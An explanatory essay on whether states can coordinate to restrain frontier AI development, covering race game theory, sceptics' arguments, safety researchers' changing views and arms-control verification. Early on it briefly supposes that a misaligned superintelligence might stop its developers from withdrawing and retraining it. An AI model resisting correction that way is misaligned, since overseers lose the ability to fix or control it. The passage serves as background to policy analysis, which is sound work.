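# Can governments coordinate on advanced AI? The case for and against relying on state action

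## What government coordination on AI would mean, and who doubts it

Government coordination on AI means states restraining the development of the most capable AI systems in compatible ways, so that one country doesn't lose the lead to another by being cautious. States can do this through a treaty, but they also coordinate when they pass similar laws without signing anything, when their scientists keep to a common norm, or when enough of the people in charge come to agree on what is dangerous. Many people who worry about advanced AI doubt that any of this will happen on the scale they think necessary. Some others think it might well happen and would do harm.

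The restraint would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Building these models takes a great deal of compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI. Developers often measure compute in operations. Future models could reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.

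One fear about superintelligence is misalignment, an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Developers can withdraw a misaligned chatbot and retrain it, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them. Another fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Progress may then speed up, which could leave very little time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point at which nobody can do much about it. Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from effectively zero to 99 per cent, with many near 10 per cent.

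Anyone who takes even the 10 per cent seriously has a familiar reason to look to the state, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, while most of the harm it avoids would have fallen on strangers. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would be a halt, meaning a stop to the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A milder aim is pacing, which means controlling the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it.

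### From voluntary accords to a treaty

"Government action" covers very different measures. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column covers verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

| Form | What it involves | Needs a rival state's consent? | Needs verification between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Governments or companies announce what they intend to do, with no penalty for failing | No | No |
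| Disclosure rule | A law makes developers publish safety plans or report incidents | No | No |
| Licensing | A developer needs a permit before it trains or releases a model above some threshold | No | No |
| Parallel national laws | Several states pass compatible laws and each enforces its own | No, though the rival must reach a similar judgement | Helpful |
| Incident hotline | Governments agree to warn each other quickly when something goes wrong | Yes | No |
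| Verified limits | States cap compute or capabilities and check one another | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty-based halt | States stop frontier development together and enforce the stop | Yes | Yes |

The order is only rough. One government can set up a licensing office with the power to stop a company outright, but even a hotline, which restrains nobody, needs two governments that may distrust each other.

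A reason to doubt one form of coordination may not apply to another. If no inspection could ever find a secret training run in a rival's military data centre, that would be a serious objection to a treaty limiting compute, but not to a law requiring domestic companies to report accidents. Success with one form may not carry over either. Passing a disclosure law shows that companies will accept paperwork, but it is little evidence that they would accept an order to stop development.

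People who argue about "regulation" often have very different policies in mind. In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, called for an international shutdown. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. It is easy to doubt that governments will do that, but this doesn't settle whether they would adopt licensing.

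### Will not, cannot, should not

Sceptics also conflate three claims: that governments will not coordinate, that they cannot, and that they should not. The first is a forecast. The second is that governments would lack the tools or the time even if they had ample political will, meaning a readiness to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk. The third is a judgement that the results would not be good.

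Governments will not coordinate on AI if they cannot, but they may also fail to do so when they could. Someone who argues that governments should not restrain AI usually has to assume that they could, since otherwise there would be nothing to object to.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A poll can inform the forecast, for instance, but it cannot show whether one country can detect another's hidden data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States in June and found that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86 per cent want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. This makes it harder to argue that politicians will hold back for fear of voters, though it does not show that voters would punish inaction, because people who favour a rule when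 a pollster asks may never think of it at an election.

Relying on state action means making plans that fail if governments do nothing, while contributing to it means spending effort to make action more likely or better. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of an adequate agreement at 5 per cent and thinks that a career's work might raise it to 5.1 per cent. She would be foolish to count on an agreement, but the work could still be worthwhile, depending on the value of those 0.1 percentage points and what else she could do with the time. Someone who puts the chance at 95 per cent might reasonably rely on governments and see little left to contribute.

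### The sceptical argument

Put together from the things that doubters commonly say, the argument against relying on governments has five premises.

1. States are locked in a race. Each expects to lose wealth or security if it holds back and its rivals do not.
2. They could not verify a deal. Software is easy to hide, and an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.
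3. Precedent is poor. States have seldom given up a technology that promised them great advantage.
4. Governments would not act in time. Legislation is slow, AI is fast, and a warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe) may come too late or change nothing.
5. If they acted, they would act badly, through ignorance, through capture by the industry, or by hobbling careful developers while reckless ones carry on.

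From these the sceptic concludes that people who want to reduce the danger should put their hopes elsewhere.

The premises support different claims. Bad incentives are a reason to think that states will not restrain themselves. If verification were impossible, that would be a reason to think that, for some kinds of agreement, they cannot. Only the premise about bad action bears directly on whether they should. That premise would still stand if all the others were refuted, and it would matter more, because governments would then be both able and likely to take the bad action it describes.

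The premises are also not independent. Good verification would reduce the pressure to race, because a state that can see its rival holding back has less reason to press on. Where arms control has failed, it has often been because states feared falling behind or could not check each other, so a sceptic who treats the record of past treaties as wholly separate evidence is counting some of the same facts twice. Governments also face a trade-off between acting too late and acting badly, since waiting for better knowledge helps them avoid clumsy rules but delays the rules. The following sections test each premise separately.

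### Three kinds of doubter

The people who make these arguments want very different things. Some are AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Many of these researchers would welcome an enforced halt but despair of getting one.

Market-minded critics distrust regulation generally. They expect officials to know less than the companies they oversee, and they expect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Such critics may still expect AI to have large effects. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, disputes the case for regulating AI now but expects an economic upheaval. He restated his position in *AI Risk Again* after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had prompted calls to slow AI down. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably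 go through a transition lasting about a decade at some time in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

Realists in international relations argue that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will protect them. A state will therefore keep an agreement only as long as it suits that state. On this view, the quality of the regulators and the sincerity of the diplomats hardly matter.

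Not everyone who works on national security wants to race regardless of the risk, though. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, put 70 questions to national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, supported the survey. A realist can accept the finding and reply that frightened officials on both sides may race anyway.

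These three camps all doubt government coordination, but their reasons can conflict. One says that governments are too weak to stop AI, and another says that they are too powerful to be trusted with the job. A reader who combines all three camps' objections into a single case will end up with a more pessimistic view than any of them has argued for.

### How opinion moved among safety researchers

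Before ChatGPT, safety researchers who wanted governments to restrain AI tended not to say so publicly. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from late 2023, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled that for about five years people working on AI policy had usually been the ones urging others most strongly to say less about extinction. They feared looking foolish and discrediting the subject. The other participant, a policy worker in Washington who posts as OliviaJ, had some sympathy with them. She had heard secondhand of someone whose colleagues took them less seriously after they raised extinction in a congressional office.

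There was also an argument for not confronting the AI industry. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climatologists, who are separate from the oil business, nearly all agree about the harm. In AI, the acknowledged experts were the people building it, so the argument went that it was better to win them over first rather than antagonise them with talk of bans. One researcher who had made this argument dropped it after coming to expect advanced AI around 2030 instead of 2040, which left too little time for persuasion.

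In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard, and that the right course is still to improve the odds as far as possible. Four days later a pseudonymous writer, lc, who was also pessimistic, proposed a different response in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*. lc argued that people who feared AI should persuade the researchers at the leading laboratories to stop. LessWrong's *AI Governance* index lists the post with 694 points from readers. lc called such thinking taboo, but others denied it, and one said he had been discussing the idea on and off for five years. The turning point in open discussion came that December, when Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing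 down AI*, wrote of a "quasi-taboo" and asked her colleagues to reconsider.

People replying to Katja Grace's essay disagreed about what outsiders would do once they recognised the danger of AI. A researcher who had left MIRI for academia in about 2017 wrote that drivers, academics and strangers at parties grasped the danger easily, and that safety researchers had been planning more drastic measures than they would need if they could expect outsiders to act sensibly. One of the people who run LessWrong agreed that outsiders might recognise the risk, but said that many who had done so went on to build AI. He also denied that coordination had been a forbidden subject, and said the pandemic had left him with less hope for coordination.

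In 2023, many people said publicly what they had been saying privately, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, an article by Yudkowsky, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Habryka thinks these were what moved policy, and that the researchers could have spoken out at least a year earlier. OliviaJ was not convinced that they could have done so before ChatGPT without the ridicule they feared, and Habryka granted that this might be right. The disagreement can't be settled, but it bears on whether the silence was a serious mistake or whether the public had to see a system like ChatGPT before it would take the warnings seriously.

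By the end of that year some people were revising their views. A researcher then at OpenAI wrote that the "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT and ought to learn more from the error than they had. One of the pessimists conceded that he had been wrong to believe no development would seem alarming enough to change the politics. But he thought it was still unclear how much pessimism was warranted, since governments might yet intervene in catastrophically counterproductive ways. Several of the old pessimists have similarly retreated from saying that governments will not act to saying that they may act badly.

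Opinion has not settled since then. In 2024 MIRI, which had long focused on technical research, said it would probably rank policy and communications above that research. The researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named sensible regulation and technical solutions among their main hopes, but disagreed about what their movement had got wrong. Some thought it had put people off with extreme views, and others thought it had contributed to a race by supporting the leading companies. A year later, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* still complained that there was little discussion of governance on LessWrong.

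At a February 2026 gathering of people who lead work on existential risk, advocacy and policy were among the fields attendees most wanted to expand, and only about 15 per cent chose technical safety research. The organisers had invited a fairly like-minded group, so this is weak evidence of what others think. Attendees were also choosing where to put effort, which need not be where they expect success. One attendee who wanted much more work on a slowdown or a pause agreed that it was "a heavy lift", but favoured it because the alternatives looked so fragile.

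## Whether states are locked in a race

Sceptics of coordination start from the premise that each state must build advanced AI because its rival will. In a well-known 2024 version of this argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a government alarmed enough about AI to want a safety treaty would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so any agreement would be unstable. Hunter Ash, a commentator unsympathetic to the safety movement, added in 2026 that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to superintelligence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the pessimists are right, building superintelligence amounts to using it, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes both men and disagrees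 with them.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the phrase in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

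That complaint fits an assurance game equally well. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and defection if it expects defection, so a company can't safely slow down alone there either. The two games differ in that a company sure that everyone else had stopped would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but stop too in an assurance game.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. At face value, these are the preferences of players in an assurance game. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, since it also gains when its rivals stop and so has every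 reason to sound willing.

### Three games

In her 2022 essay, Grace used three small games to show how much depends on how dangerous the technology is. In these games, two players each choose whether to build it.

The "arms race" is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player spends 1 unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. The sole builder gains 9 and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Building is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 9 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't build and −1 instead of −10 if the rival does. Yet when both build, they end up at −1, and they would have stayed at 0 if neither had built.

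In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. A builder also loses the 1 it spent, for a total of −11. A player who holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back and −10 if the rival builds, so neither player ever has a reason to build. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain from it. The players only need to understand that building would destroy everything.

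The "safety-or-suicide race" lies in between, since building brings disaster only with some probability p, assumed to be the same whether one player builds or both do. A sole builder gains 9 if all goes well and loses 11 if it doesn't, for an average of 9 − 20p. The player who holds back loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster. If both build, each loses 1 for certain and another 10 if disaster strikes, for an average of −1 − 10p. If neither builds, each still gets 0.

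If the rival holds back, building pays only when 9 − 20p is above 0, which means p below 0.45. If the rival builds, joining in pays when −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p below 0.9. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is under 0.45 and an assurance game between 0.45 and 0.9. Above 0.9, nobody gains by building, whatever the other side does. Grace took p to be 0.5, which gives these expected payoffs (yours first, then your rival's):

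| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

The numbers 0.45 and 0.9 are illustrative, not estimates. The same sequence of games appears with other numbers, as long as winning is worth more than the cost of building.

An assurance game can still end in a race, and it may not take much suspicion. Suppose p is 0.5 and you think your rival is building with probability q. On average you lose 10q if you hold back and 1 + 5q if you build, so building is the better choice once q passes 20 per cent. That is true even if you are three-quarters sure that your rival is holding back. The more dangerous the technology, the more suspicion it takes to justify building. The threshold is 50 per cent when p is 0.6, and nearly 88 per cent when p is 0.8.

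### Extinction is worse than losing

In these games a disaster is no worse for a player than losing to the rival, which seems far too mild if the disaster is extinction. If a disaster is instead a loss of 100 rather than 10, a sole builder expects 9 − 110p, and the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once p reaches about 0.08.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point without the building cost. If winning is worth W and disaster is a loss of D, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when p, the chance of disaster, reaches W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. At ninety-nine times, it is 1 per cent. Ash had written that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is roughly right if extinction is exactly as bad as victory is good, which few people would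 accept on reflection. One reader of the post objected that the value of victory could exceed the harm of extinction if the winner gets to shape the whole future, and added that advanced AI might keep an ageing leader from dying.

Making the disaster worse does not move the upper threshold, though. If the rival is certain to build, you face the disaster with chance p whether or not you join in, so its size does not affect your decision. Staying out only adds the risk of being dominated if things go well. A worse disaster therefore gives both sides more reason to want an agreement, but gives neither a reason to stop while the other continues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a version of this race in which the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is.

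Suspicion matters here too. A leader who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and thinks disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat, is in an assurance game but should still build if they learn that the chance the rival is building is more than one in five.

### What the small games leave out

In these games, both players agree about p, but real governments may not. If they disagree, one confident government can be enough to start a race that the other thinks will probably kill everyone. Suppose one puts p at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. The optimist will build whatever the other does. The pessimist would hold back if the optimist did, but since the optimist is building, the pessimist builds too and expects a payoff of −7.

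The problem gets worse with more players. If ten states or companies could build advanced AI, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of preferring restraint, the chance that all ten preferred it would be only about 35 per cent. In practice their views would not be independent, because they would see much of the same evidence. A frightening result in one country's laboratories might raise p everywhere, and a run of reassuring results might lower it.

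Aschenbrenner's worry about being left behind for good changes the payoffs. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a permanent monopoly, the prize may be far more than 10. With a prize of 100 and the loss from disaster still at 10, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until p reaches 0.9. But the fear of losing, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes, cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure that the rival has stopped has no defeat to fear. It does mean that less suspicion is enough to make a player race. In the table above, doubling the loser's loss halves the tipping point from 20 per cent to 10.

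The games also treat the rival's choice as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the race view's own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that rational states concerned with survival face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

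Finally, safety research can help a rival. Grace built a richer model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, the side with more capability work is likelier to finish first, and part of one side's safety work carries over to the other. She then chose numbers that sound like a case for racing:

- Unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 per cent chance of fixing the world in some mediocre state.
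- The rival puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- The rival is also a slightly worse winner, with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling even a well-aligned AI's results.
- Going from no safety work to nothing but safety work cuts your own chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero.
- Half the value of your safety work reaches the rival.

In this case the best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race. Your safety research takes the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. This result depends heavily on the rival using your research, so anyone who thinks Beijing or Washington would ignore it should expect a different answer. Grace herself has little faith in the model. She offers it as evidence that the right speed is hard to guess, even against a racing opponent.

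### How competition erodes safety

The small games fix the chance of disaster in advance, but in an older model it depends on how fiercely the teams compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

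A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range with maximum μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then in equilibrium (where no team gains by changing only its own choice) every team sets its safety at μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. When μ is 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. That chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams at full enmity, and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity.

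Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the teams learn one another's capabilities. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, but a leader who doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to gamble. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

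The teams in this model cannot decline to build, so it can't show whether states would agree to stop. It is better evidence about what happens to caution once a race is on. There it supports the sceptic, because teams can cut corners without being stupid or malicious.

The finding that information can encourage corner-cutting is also easy to misapply, because it concerns information about how strong a rival is. In an assurance game, a state needs to know that its rival has stopped. An inspection might reveal both, which is one reason the design of verification matters.

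### Newer models

In most models from the past two years, the type of game depends on how the players weigh disaster against victory. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people in most or all cognitive tasks that matter to the economy or the military. The first country to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

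The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game otherwise. Here x is the slower country's chance of winning, A and B are the payoffs for first and second place, and c is the shared cost. If x is 30 per cent, for example, accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile only when the shared cost is less than a fifth of the gap between the two payoffs. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also found that adding shared catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

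Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because a country that cheats can expect retaliation. But this game ends when someone succeeds, so the threat of retaliation works best while AGI still looks distant and AI developed at the baseline pace is already bringing substantial benefits. If both sides think the next round may be the last, they expect few further chances to punish cheating. On this account, restraint is easiest to arrange early, before most officials are convinced they need it.

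Most of these models give the rivals equal chances of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, if the winner races, and no chance if the winner pauses. Its formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states that see the contest as winner-takes-all and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Both race if they consider losing control less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

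Now suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88 times in 100 if both are equally careful. When losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. The paper calls this "subversion", and it gives some support to Americans who fear that China would exploit a pause, though in this range the leader still does better by pausing. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, but its results do not especially favour the institute's cause.

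An AI developer can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again, so it is unrealistic to treat racing or pausing as a one-time choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed in this way. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. When the risk is low, keeping pace with safety research forever is not an equilibrium. In a middle range, both pacing and permanent all-out racing are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

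The lower cut-off is the extra growth in profits that the two companies would get by racing together instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. If the danger per unit of time is smaller than that, either company gains by breaking away. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a company that can hide an advanced internal model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

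*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by the same two economists, is about stopping for good, where trust matters as much as risk. Each company suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a rival's stop faster can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each company is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

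Unlike some other recent models, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives states no reason for restraint. It treats the contest between economies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each drives safety down to the minimum. But it assumes that each economy maximises its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster that hits both. Including such a term could change the conclusion. The assumption may still fairly describe how some security officials think, since strategic defeat feels immediate to them and misalignment does not.

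### Leaders who think the risk is small

The race view is strongest when a leader sincerely puts p at 1 or 2 per cent and does not regard extinction as vastly worse than defeat. Such a leader is in a prisoner's dilemma and would build even after seeing proof that the rival had stopped, so reassurance about the rival won't help. It makes no difference that p is in fact higher, because people act on their own estimates.

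Even then, states could escape the race. When p is 0.2 in the small game, a lone builder expects to gain 5, so a penalty of more than 5 that reliably fell on lone builders would remove the incentive to build alone. But someone would have to detect the cheating and impose the penalty, so an agreement would have to do much more than reassure states.

Much therefore depends on what the people in charge believe about the danger. Among company heads, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. Much less is known about heads of state. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see more danger than they used to, and cite the summits and safety institutes that followed the open letters of 2023.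 These are weak evidence that governments would be willing to stop, since founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

If company heads do believe what they say, it is less obvious why they keep racing. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, raised this question in April. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge and imminent risk, and all are rich, capable and well connected. Grace asked what would stop the four of them if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause. They would also need China's leader, but she asked whether they really had no way to reach him, or nothing he wanted. In 2022 she had made a related argument about governments, that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

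Her question is a useful corrective to vague talk of geopolitics, but it has some answers. The four men don't control every frontier developer, and they have investors. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a company head who tried to stop might soon lose the job. Amodei himself answered in January that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

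The four have since moved closer together in public. In September Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. It is now harder to argue that they all want to race. But each may still doubt that the others would stop, and in an assurance game a fairly small doubt can keep all four building.

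## Whether states could check each other's compliance

A fairly small doubt about a rival can keep a race going, so an agreement to restrain AI would depend heavily on verification. Sceptics doubt that states could check each other's compliance without revealing too much.

Research on arms control offers the fullest account of this problem. Two states that arm against each other both bear the expense, and both would usually gain from a deal to stop, yet they rarely make one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because states refuse inspections that would also expose their military weaknesses. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The more common explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but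 the paper finds this incomplete, because a state could prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect.

### A deal without inspectors

In their model, two states are in a long dispute over a good worth 1 in each period. One state might arm, and the other monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of the good or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own arms. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to allow inspection, then whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in new arms.

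In the model, if a state's investment in arming succeeds, the balance of power shifts and everyone knows it. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt. Detection is less likely when the arming state is closed, because the monitoring state then has only spies, satellites and intercepted messages to rely on. The monitoring state can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm.

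Under a deal, the arming state doesn't invest, and the monitoring state offers it a better share in return. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the deal is over. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The terms are:

- δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds.
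- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has failed.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by having a deal.
- k is the cost of investing.
- W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms.
- V is what it would get if the deal collapsed and it had no new arms.

The left side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

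Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the disputed good worth 20 over all periods. Without a deal, the monitoring state can expect 13 and the arming state 5, and conflict wastes the other 2, so S is 2. New arms would raise what the arming state can expect from 5 to 17, so W − V is 12. If an investment costs 0.2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the right side is 0.94 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, where τ is the monitoring state's chance per period of detecting a failed attempt. The deal can hold if τ is at least 44 per cent.

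These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that detection need not be close to certain. The chance of detection needed depends heavily on how quickly a state can arm. If the chance of success per period rises to 15 per cent, the monitoring state needs a 76 per cent chance of detection, and at 20 per cent even certain detection would not be enough. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming short periods, so that little arming can happen before the other side reacts. That assumption may not suit AI if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one within weeks.

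Fear of the technology has the opposite effect. In the model, new arms threaten only the other side, but a disaster that strikes their owner is easy to add. If the arming state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new capability would destroy everything it has, W falls from 17 to 11.9, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 44 per cent to about 16 per cent. Governments that take misalignment seriously can therefore rely on weaker verification, provided each knows that the other takes it seriously too.

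### A deal with inspectors

If spies and satellites aren't good enough, the arming state has to let inspectors in. The same inequality must then hold with the higher detection chance that inspections bring, and with S and V adjusted because the monitoring state might punish cheating by attacking while the other is exposed. A deal with inspections must also satisfy

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V꜀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

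Wₒ is what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict it started while the other state was open to inspection. V꜀ is what the arming state could expect with no deal and while closed to inspection. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, and the right side is the value of all periods together. The monitoring state could use what its inspectors have learned to attack, and the arming state could throw the inspectors out and arm. If the values of those two options add up to more than there is to share, no division will keep both states in the deal.

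In the example, the monitoring state could expect 13 from a conflict before inspections began. The inequality holds only if inspections raise this to no more than about 14. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection will always support a deal if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, however great the temptation to cheat. If inspections reveal a lot, there may be no level that satisfies both sides.

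Coe and Vaynman prove that, without a deal, the arming state stays closed to avoid giving its rival an advantage in a conflict. It can't be trying to hide its intentions, because everybody already knows it will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal protection. He had good reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took his resistance as a sign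 that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war. That may be too confident, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, but the case does show that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has little to hide.

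Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor its construction. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, and only inspectors could keep track of them. Inspectors had already done this in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, so the powers knew that the method worked. Britain still refused inspectors at home. It feared that if France saw how low British stocks of war material had run, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

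The trade-off sometimes eased during the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites made it possible to count missiles from above. Satellites were not enough for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It then proposed inspecting a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment for the same treaty that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. It adds that there is no comparable method for detecting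 a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

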